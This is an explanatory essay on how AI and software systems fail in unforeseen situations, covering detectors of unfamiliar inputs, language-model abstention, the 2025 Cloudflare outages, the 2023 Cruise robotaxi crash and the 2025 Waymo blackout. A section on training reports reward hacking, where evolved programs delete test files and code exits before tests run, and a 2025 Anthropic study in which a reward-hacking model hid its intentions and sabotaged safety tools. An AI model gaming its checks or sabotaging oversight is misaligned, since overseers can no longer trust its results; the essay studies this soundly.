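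In one small experiment, a network trained to separate cars from trucks labelled many pictures of dogs as "truck", with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. In another, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because nothing in its training had required it to tell them apart. A detector using those features scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

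Detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, show several objects. A classifier is unsure which label to give them, so the detector tends to flag them even though they are ordinary training data.

For larger models, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar ImageNet pictures. At that setting, the softmax threshold rule also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar pictures across 14 models and three sets of pictures. Three other scores based on the same outputs all let through more than 60%. Results were worse for text, where a language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another accepted between 83% and 96% of sentence pairs from two unfamiliar collections.

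They also tried the obvious repairs, including adding a catch-all class trained on examples of "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. An "other" class trained this way covers only things similar to the examples its developers thought of.

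Training a model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most tests. But it cut accuracy by over ten percentage points on altered versions of familiar pictures, which the model should have handled. Statistical methods that estimate uncertainty in a model's parameters got worse at detection as the training data grew, because this uncertainty shrinks with more data whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist.

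Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, using features from the largest model they tested, an image model trained on internet-scale data. Even on a hard set of unfamiliar pictures, the classifier's score was only a little over 0.05 below perfect, so the features contained most of the information a detector would need. Actual detectors did much worse, largely because they had no way to identify the useful features, which differed from one set of unfamiliar pictures to the next. To choose the right features, designers need examples of the inputs they failed to anticipate.

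### The case for using detectors anyway

Li and colleagues call the whole approach fundamentally flawed, but their figures also show that bigger models, trained on more varied data, miss far fewer unfamiliar inputs. On the hard set, the smallest model missed 83% to 86%, depending on the score, and the largest missed 45% to 56%. On pictures of textures, such as stripes, the largest model missed 33% to 48%. A detector that catches between half and two thirds of unfamiliar inputs is well short of a guarantee, but most safety devices don't guarantee protection either.

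Whether a detector is worth having depends on how many false alarms it raises. The table applies measured detection rates to the earlier invented example, with the same 1,000 unanticipated runs in a million and the same rates of harm. Each detector rejects 5% of familiar inputs, so it raises 49,950 false alarms over the 999,000 familiar runs.

| Detector | Unanticipated runs caught | Harmful runs if false alarms are harmless | Harmful runs if one false alarm in 200 causes an accident |
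| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Average softmax rule in Li and colleagues' tests | 335 | 349 | 599 |
| Largest model with its best score, on textures | 668 | 199 | 449 |

Even the average detector is clearly worth using in a program that sorts photographs, where a false alarm wastes a few seconds. In a car that brakes at each alarm, the average detector would be worse than having none, and the best one would help only a little. The table probably also overstates how well the detectors work, since test pictures are only stand-ins for situations that nobody foresaw.

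### Language models that answer when they should abstain

A language model can abstain by saying that it does not know, asking for a missing detail, or pointing out that the question rests on a mistake. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models do this, using 20 sets of questions that include over 35,000 with no definite answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others have a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also took standard mathematics and science problems and deleted everything except the final question. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

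Models almost always declined to answer one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never declined on a set of medical questions with missing information. Model size made hardly any difference. Versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average.

Training models to reason step by step made them less likely to abstain when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models gave more correct answers to questions that had one, but on questions they should have declined to answer, they abstained 24% less on average and often invented the missing information. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose further, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

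The written reasoning often contained doubts that then disappeared from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it is not. As with the Uber car's class "other", the system had registered a problem, but the next step did not use that information. This kind of failure is more hopeful than a confident error because developers have a signal to work with. Kirichenko and colleagues found that adding instructions on when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention, though they doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness.

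The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, so the percentages may be a poor guide to models in use at the end of 2026. The results are also limited because every question belongs to a type the researchers had already identified, such as questions with a missing detail or a false premise. A model could learn to abstain on all of those types and still confidently answer a question of a type they had not identified.

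### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of this behaviour to how developers train and grade models. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. They derive a lower bound on errors: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. A program that always replied "I don't know" would avoid false answers, but it would imitate the text poorly.

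Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets three right and 27 wrong, and scores 73. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that human raters, whose preferences developers also use in training, often favour confident answers over hedged ones.

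Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for false answers would not outweigh them. The simplest change is to deduct c points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns p − c × (1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If it loses nine points, the threshold rises to 90%. This is the threshold rule for abstention again, with the penalty setting τ, so it has the same weakness. The penalty discourages guesses that the model rates as doubtful, but not a false answer that it rates as 98% likely to be right.

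OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher under the usual scoring. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. The newer model abstained much more often, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour considerably within one generation. But when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right, 26 times out of 48.

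## Default values: the Cloudflare outage of 2025 and training runs that exploit an error

A model's abstention only helps if the program that receives its output recognises it as one. Software often treats an error value as an ordinary one, like the thermostat program that mistakes a broken sensor for freezing weather. On 18 November 2025 this happened with an AI system that scores website visitors for Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. About 20% of all websites use Cloudflare, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). When two versions of Cloudflare's software met the same error, one stopped serving pages and the other kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero.

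### A file that outgrew its limit

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the outage on the day it happened. For each request to a customer's website, a machine-learning model computes a bot score, which estimates whether a person or an automated program (a bot) sent the request. The model computes this score from features, which are individual traits of the request. Bot operators change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilds the file that lists these features every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

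A program builds the file by querying a database system for the names of the columns in a certain table. The query did not specify which database the table was in. This made no difference while only one database was visible to the program, but at 11:05 UTC Cloudflare introduced a permissions change that revealed a second database containing the underlying copies of the same tables. The query then returned duplicate columns, and the program wrote them into the feature file.

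The software that reads the file allowed at most 200 features, so that it could reserve a fixed amount of memory in advance. Cloudflare was using about 60, and the new file went over the limit. (The account describes the file as having doubled, but twice 60 is only 120. The number of features must have more than tripled, which the account does not explain.)

The designers had therefore anticipated an oversized file, at least to the extent of checking for one, and the check worked and returned an error. They had apparently not anticipated that a change in database permissions could produce such a file. The people who changed the permissions meant to make more tables visible, but whoever wrote the query had assumed that only one database would ever appear in the results.

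The first errors appeared at 11:20 or 11:28 (the account gives both times). Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so every five minutes the program produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database it used. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on outside equipment, went down at the same time. The debugging tools also slowed the network, because they automatically collect extra information about unhandled errors and there were now so many of them.

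Engineers stopped the distribution of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had restored an old one across the network. The last services recovered at 17:06. X, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those affected, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service. Cloudflare later said the main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but in its own timeline just over three hours passed between the first errors and the repair.

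### An error page or a score of zero

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version had no code to handle a failure to read the file, so the program stopped and visitors saw an error page. The old version produced no error page but gave every request a bot score of zero.

Real scores run from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Cloudflare's *Bot scores* explains that zero means "not computed", not that a request is safe or human. Zero is outside the normal range, which makes it a better default than the thermostat's zero degrees. But customers write rules that compare the score with a threshold. One sample rule in Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, which Cloudflare was already suggesting before the outage, blocks every request with a score below 30, except those from known good bots such as search engines.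 This rule also blocks human visitors if their score is zero.

The same page now also suggests a different pair of rules. One blocks requests with a score of exactly 1, and the other challenges those with scores from 2 to 29, requiring the visitor to pass a check before entering. A score of zero matches neither rule, so a site with this pair would have admitted everyone.

| Software and customer's rule | Human visitors | Bots |
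| --- | --- | --- |
| New version | Error page | Error page |
| Old version, blocks scores below 30 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Old version, blocks 1 and challenges 2 to 29 | Admitted | Admitted |
| Old version, no rule that uses the score | Admitted | Admitted, as usual |

The third row is inferred from the rules. Cloudflare reports only that customers who blocked bots saw large numbers of false positives, and that those who didn't use the score saw no effect. Cloudflare's programmers had not decided what should happen to a visitor when the model failed, so the outcome depended, by accident, on each customer's rule.

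The zero score is also harder to notice than the error page. A site owner whose rule blocked everyone would see a sudden rise in blocked bots, which looks like an attack that the detector is handling well. An owner whose rules let everyone in might see nothing unusual.

An explicit marker for "no score" would avoid the confusion with low scores, but the next program still needs an instruction for handling it. Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, shows what can happen without one. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a kill switch, a fallback that lets engineers quickly disable a rule that misbehaves. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped that action, but a later step looked for the result of the skipped rules, found no value and crashed. Visitors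 to sites that together account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic got errors for some 25 minutes. Only the old version of the software failed this time, because of faulty code that had been there for years.

### Failing closed or failing open

In November the new version failed closed and let nobody through. Failing closed is also the traditional advice for security. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle* traces it to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, which set out eight principles for protecting information. Their principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. The default then covers every case the designers overlooked. It also makes mistakes easier to find, because people the system wrongly refuses tend to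 complain, while those it wrongly admits may never mention it.

Massacci objects that this reasoning assumes the purpose of a system is to use information. If a computer refuses to show Alice a file, she still has whatever she had before. Refusal can do much more damage when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, attackers flooded a heating system's internet connection with traffic. The controllers were built to restart when they lost their connection. Restarting did not stop the attack, so they kept restarting, and the heating in the affected blocks shut down.

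The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines "fail safe" as a way of failing that prevents damage to property and life but may compromise security. It defines "fail secure" as a way of failing that preserves security but may still cause damage. Despite their name, Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" are closer to "fail secure".

Security catalogues still treat failing open as a fault. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* defines it as falling back to a state less secure than other available options. MITRE also lists it under *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, the category for badly handled errors in a widely used list of security risks for web software. Cloudflare nevertheless promised more "fail-open" error handling after its two outages. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between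 security and reliability. That seems to me to describe the November outage too, since different Cloudflare services needed different answers.

Cloudflare Access, which checks the identity of people logging in to company applications, failed closed. Most people who tried to log in got an error page, and none of them reached the application. Letting them all in unchecked would have been far worse. Cloudflare's email filter lost one of its sources of information about senders and kept running without it. The filter detected spam less accurately for a while, but mail kept arriving and Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers.

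For bot detection, a rough sum shows what the choice depends on. Let b be the share of requests that come from bots, H the harm from turning away one person, and B the harm from admitting one bot. Failing open is better if

b × B < (1 − b) × H.

If 30% of requests come from bots, failing open is better unless admitting a bot does more than 2⅓ times as much harm as turning away a person. A news site would probably fail open, while a bank might fail closed on a page where bots try out stolen passwords. But this calculation uses the normal share of bots. If attackers can cause the error themselves, they will send as many bots as possible while the site is open, and that share could approach 100%.

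### Using the last good file

Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies two places where a better default would probably have kept the November outage from affecting customers. The software that read the feature file could have used validated defaults instead of stopping. When the bot detector failed, the main traffic software could have let requests through with a passable classification instead of dropping them.

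In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Its software now rejects a feature file it cannot read and keeps using the previous one, which the company calls "fail stale". If no previous file is available, bot detection fails open. For other products, engineers chose between failing open and failing closed case by case. An old file is a good fallback because a five-minute-old list of features is nearly as useful as a new one, though it gets less useful the longer the problem lasts.

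This fallback starts only if the software recognises the file as bad. A file with 120 features, half of them duplicates, would have stayed under the limit of 200 and loaded normally, even if it made the bot scores less accurate. Cloudflare's other main change covers some of these cases. It now sends most configuration changes to a small part of the network first, monitors the effects, and reverses the change automatically if something goes wrong. Like a circuit breaker, this responds to the damage itself, but the engineers still have to choose which signs of damage to monitor, and a gradual decline in the accuracy of bot scores is much harder to measure than a rise in error pages.

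The outage also hindered people who might have helped. Most customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel could not change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that had failed. Security systems kept some Cloudflare staff from using the tools they needed. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 employees.

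### When training finds the default

An attacker may deliberately cause an error to trigger a default that favours them. Training can lead a model to do the same without anyone intending it, because training makes any behaviour that scores well more common.

Suppose developers train an agent on a task and give it +1 for success, −1 for failure, and 0 if the run crashes, since a crash tells them little about its skill. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time can expect

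0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

per attempt. If it crashes every run, it gets 0, so training favours crashing. With a probability p of success, an attempt is worth 2p − 1 on average, which is below zero whenever p is below 50%. Most agents start out below that on a hard task. An agent that always crashes also gets no more practice, so it may never reach the 80% success rate at which attempts would earn 0.6.

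Training can learn to cause the crash even if it is rare at first. If one run in a million crashes by chance, a tester who tries 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing a crash. A training process with ten million runs will encounter about ten, and each time the higher score makes the actions that led to the crash more likely.

The obvious fix is to score a crash as −1, like any other failure, so that attempting the task is never worse than crashing. But developers may want to keep the zero for an agent that stops and asks for help. Kalai and colleagues recommend the same scoring for language models, so that abstaining scores higher than a doubtful guess. Developers therefore have to record crashes and requests for help separately, because if the scoring program receives both as zero, it cannot reward one more than the other.

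### From evolved programs to language models

Researchers ran into this problem long before today's language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to programs or designs and keep the versions that score best. Several of the algorithms found a default that the scoring software counted as success.

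| Task | What evolved | Why it scored well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair a faulty sorting program | A program that always returned an empty list | An empty list contains nothing out of order |
| Produce output that matches stored files | A program that deleted the stored files | The test gave full marks when the files were missing |
| Brake a landing aircraft gently | Braking forces too large for the computer to store | The number rolled over to zero, which counted as no strain on the aircraft |
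| Win at five-in-a-row on an endless board | A first move extremely far away | Opponents' programs ran out of memory and forfeited |

The aircraft's zero, like the old Cloudflare software's mistake, is an error that looks like a number. The deleted files show that a program can also trigger a default in the software that grades it, so changing the score for the program's own crashes would not have helped. The other candidate programs in that case also got perfect scores, although they were still broken.

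Researchers remembered these anecdotes because they were surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often training runs exploit errors. They probably also overrepresent the cases that were easy to catch. The aircraft results aroused suspicion because they were nearly perfect almost immediately. A default that raised scores by two or three per cent might have gone unnoticed.

Repairs to the scoring usually worked in the end, but sometimes one loophole led to another. In a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. After the physicists corrected the model, the algorithm found a result that broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. The aircraft experiment helped to start a field that uses such searches to find software bugs. Developers can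 test their own defaults this way before they train anything that matters, by running a search that is rewarded for causing errors.

Developers now use a broadly similar method to train language models to write code. They run tests on the code and reward the model when the code passes. Here too, an error or an early exit can look like success. If the scoring software passes any run that ends without reporting a failure, code can pass by ending the run before the tests begin.

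In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of what else a model learns when it exploits loopholes in its tests. The researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. Because the researchers supplied hints, the experiment is better evidence of what happens after a model exploits a loophole than of how often models find one unaided.

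The Decoder also reports that prompts strictly forbidding such tricks made sabotage and lying more likely. This may be because a model rewarded for breaking an explicit rule learns to break other rules too. If so, developers who suspect a loophole in their tests should fix the scoring before training, because telling the model not to use the loophole could make it behave worse.

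## The 2023 Cruise crash: a safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

Cloudflare's engineers could decide in advance whether each product should fail open or closed. A driverless car needs different fallbacks in different situations, so its software has to choose one while driving. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, the software in a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, chose the wrong one. The robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and stopped. It then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

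Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged the two reports' timelines and drew lessons for designers.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The robotaxi, which had nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and then fled.

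| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the robotaxi's lane while it speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the robotaxi's planning software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
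| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a fault mode |
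| 8.8 | It stops for good |

To avoid hitting her, the robotaxi would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane, but it started about half a second later. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman is more critical. The car had more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It then kept going at about the same speed after the Nissan hit her in view of its cameras. Both assessments can be right, since a slower car would have had more time to stop once she landed.

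The dragging is less disputed. Exponent says an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Staying put or pulling over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the software chose what to do after a collision. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would then pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Pulling over makes sense after the car clips a van's mirror, because stopping in the lane blocks traffic and the car may be hit from behind. But if the car has run someone over, moving may kill them.

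The software had a good way of handling uncertainty about what it had hit. For this decision, it treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a person, including objects it could not classify. Uber's test car in 2018 had treated such objects as stationary. Cruise's software kept changing its classification of the woman, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the collision.

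The software mistakenly placed the woman beside the car instead of in front of it. It located an impact using the object's tracked position just beforehand, and by then she was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane.

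The robotaxi was already in that lane, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position. If either the diagnosis or the map had been right, the car would presumably have stayed where it was. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the car apparently worked as designed, given the information it had.

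Remote staff could not prevent the dragging. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second and was already moving again. According to Cruise's interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the car's hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have avoided such waits because people had heavily criticised its robotaxis for stopping and blocking streets. Waiting works only if someone is free to answer, which was a problem for Waymo in the 2025 blackout.

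### Why a minimal risk condition is not the least risky one

Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. The term comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation. It means a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. Despite the name, the definition does not require the car to compare its options and choose the safest. A car can meet it by stopping in its lane, by leaving the traffic lanes first, or by returning to its depot. California's rules require only a "low-risk operating condition".

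The definition also mentions only the risk of a crash. Moving a car off someone trapped underneath can injure them badly even if it makes another crash less likely. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, refers to "a collision or other loss", which is broad enough to include that injury. But the broader definition helps only if the car can detect the person.

Another problem, according to the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022), is that SAE's definition lets the minimal risk condition depend on what has gone wrong with the driving system itself. If the condition is the best state that a damaged system can reach, every system reaches it by definition. Smith therefore separates the attainable condition from the expected one, which is what a working system could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road. If a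 car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in its lane may be the best it can do. But a working system would have reached the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. If the driveshaft breaks instead, even a working system might have to stop in the lane, in which case the two conditions are the same.

Smith proposes, as a minimum standard, that the car should stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. This standard fits the Cruise crash poorly because leaving traffic was the dangerous option. A woman under the car could count as preventing the move, but the software would need to detect her. In Smith's example, the system can at least detect that it has lost its sensors, but Cruise's software had no such warning.

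### Choosing a fallback requires a diagnosis

Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples of how the right way to stop depends on the fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might drive to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately. A second fallback can therefore make a car safer, but only if the software selects the right one. This is hardest in an unanticipated situation, because the car's model of its surroundings is then most likely to be wrong.

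Cruise defined five "degraded states" for malfunctions, according to how well the car could still drive. In the mildest, the car finished its shift and then went in for service. In the most severe, it stopped quickly in its lane. But the scale measured the car's condition, not how accurately the software tracked its surroundings, so a car in perfect working order could lose track of a person beneath it and still count as fully able to pull over.

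A simple calculation shows how sure the software should be before it moves the car. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car or against it, D the harm from dragging them, and W the average harm from waiting in the lane for a check, including delays and the risk that another car hits it from behind. Pulling over is better only if

p × D < W, or p < W ÷ D.

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as harmful as waiting, the car should move only if the probability of dragging someone is below one in 10,000. Cruise's software had just detected a collision with something it treated as a person, and it no longer had a reliable position for that person. Moving would have been justified only if the diagnosis of "side impact" was almost certain. To justify waiting, the software only had to detect that a collision had occurred.

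In notes on the two reports, the software engineer Luu quotes a former industry executive who described pull-over manoeuvres as "magic pixie dust making AVs safe". The remark describes the danger of assuming that a manoeuvre is safe in every situation, though it is too harsh as a general judgement, because leaving a fast lane after a breakdown is often sensible.

### Two fallbacks that helped

The robotaxi's software had stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but the car still braked because it detected occupied space ahead. It braked too late to soften the impact much, having slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph by then, but it stopped within two seconds. If the car had stayed there, this would have been a fairly good example of a fallback for an unidentified object.

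The other fallback ended the dragging. The woman's trapped body made the left rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others. According to Luu, the software took this for a failed wheel-speed sensor. This diagnosis was also wrong, but it triggered a fault mode that required the car to stop whatever the cause. Without that fault mode, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, or a full block, while looking for a place to pull over.

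Like a household circuit breaker, this trigger responded to a symptom, but it was slow. The fault mode began four seconds after the car set off again, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that Cruise described the mode as "gradually slowing to a stop". The trigger also depended on luck, since a person trapped clear of the wheels might not have caused a mismatch.

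### "Insane hypotheticals"

The day after the crash, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, who asked whether the car should have anticipated the Nissan's collision. In messages that Luu transcribes, Cruise's deputy general counsel called it "a little unrealistic" to expect the car to predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake for it. A vice president replied that the officials "tend to ask insane hypotheticals", and the counsel agreed, although this question was about a real collision. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided against grounding the fleet, which the safety and engineering teams had raised as an option.

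Koopman argues that robotaxis must be prepared for bad events they did not cause, and respond reasonably to the vast majority of them. Designers can achieve this without foreseeing each chain of events. For example, the woman might have seen the Nissan coming and run back in front of the robotaxi. Slowing down for a pedestrian stranded in traffic would have helped in both that case and the real one. Koopman similarly advises that after a collision, a car should not move until its software has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath, and this rule works however the person got there.

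Cruise's staff had a reasonable point about the first impact, since Exponent found that a human driver would probably not have avoided it, but that does not excuse the dragging. At a briefing for federal regulators on the same day, somebody said that the last thing you should do is move a car with a pedestrian under it. Participants disagree about who said this, but nobody seems to have disputed it. People at Cruise therefore understood the danger. They had apparently not anticipated that the car could run over someone in front of it while its software recorded a side impact.

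Cruise later estimated that its collision software could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too often to ignore. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten such collisions. Cruise took about three weeks to make the estimate by searching its driving data and simulating comparable situations, and it could do this only because the crash had shown its engineers what to look for.

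The company also misjudged the crash at first. Twenty minutes afterwards, its incident team graded it a minor collision, and the team took about two hours to raise it to the highest level. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning. In that day's briefings, Cruise tried to show regulators the full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

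### What the recall changed

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. It said the car would have stayed still in the October crash with the updated collision detection. The recall notice describes the defect narrowly, as one that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. It does not explain how the new software recognises such a collision, or whether a car now waits for remote staff when its diagnosis is doubtful. There was also little chance to learn how well the repair worked, because Cruise had ceased operating and none of its software was on public roads by the time the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025).

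A similar danger arose with a Zoox robotaxi in the same city on 8 May 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how someone on an electric scooter ran into the robotaxi, which was stopped and empty, and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, who had only minor injuries from the original collision. Zoox found that its software could lose track of a person lying in certain places next to a stopped or nearly stopped car. The company updated 270 vehicles. Its cars already had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but Zoox cites this as a protection at higher speeds.

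The cause differed from Cruise's, so correcting how software locates an impact would not have fixed it. Koopman's rule about locating everyone before moving could cover both cases, but only if the software assumes that a person who disappears from its sensors is still there. The car would then stay still until it had evidence that the space was clear. The drawback is that more robotaxis would stand in traffic until someone could check.

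## The 2025 San Francisco blackout: Waymo cars waiting for human confirmation

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis sent remote staff confirmation requests faster than the staff could answer them. The cars waited for an answer, unlike the Cruise robotaxi, which moved off before remote staff could step in. Some of the waiting cars blocked junctions, buses and an ambulance.

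### From a dark traffic light to a blocked street

A fire at a PG&E substation caused the blackout. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, that this is meant to keep cars from entering a junction when they shouldn't.

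The arrangement worked for several hours, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo started calling cars back at about 3 pm, but only because its own sites had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had not cancelled trips at once because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations.

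Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of just under two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) counted stops as cars when it reported "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis". Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two more. The city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

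These figures don't show how long each car stood still, so a three-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. At the March hearing, Waymo still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to a summary by the county transport authority, SFCTA.

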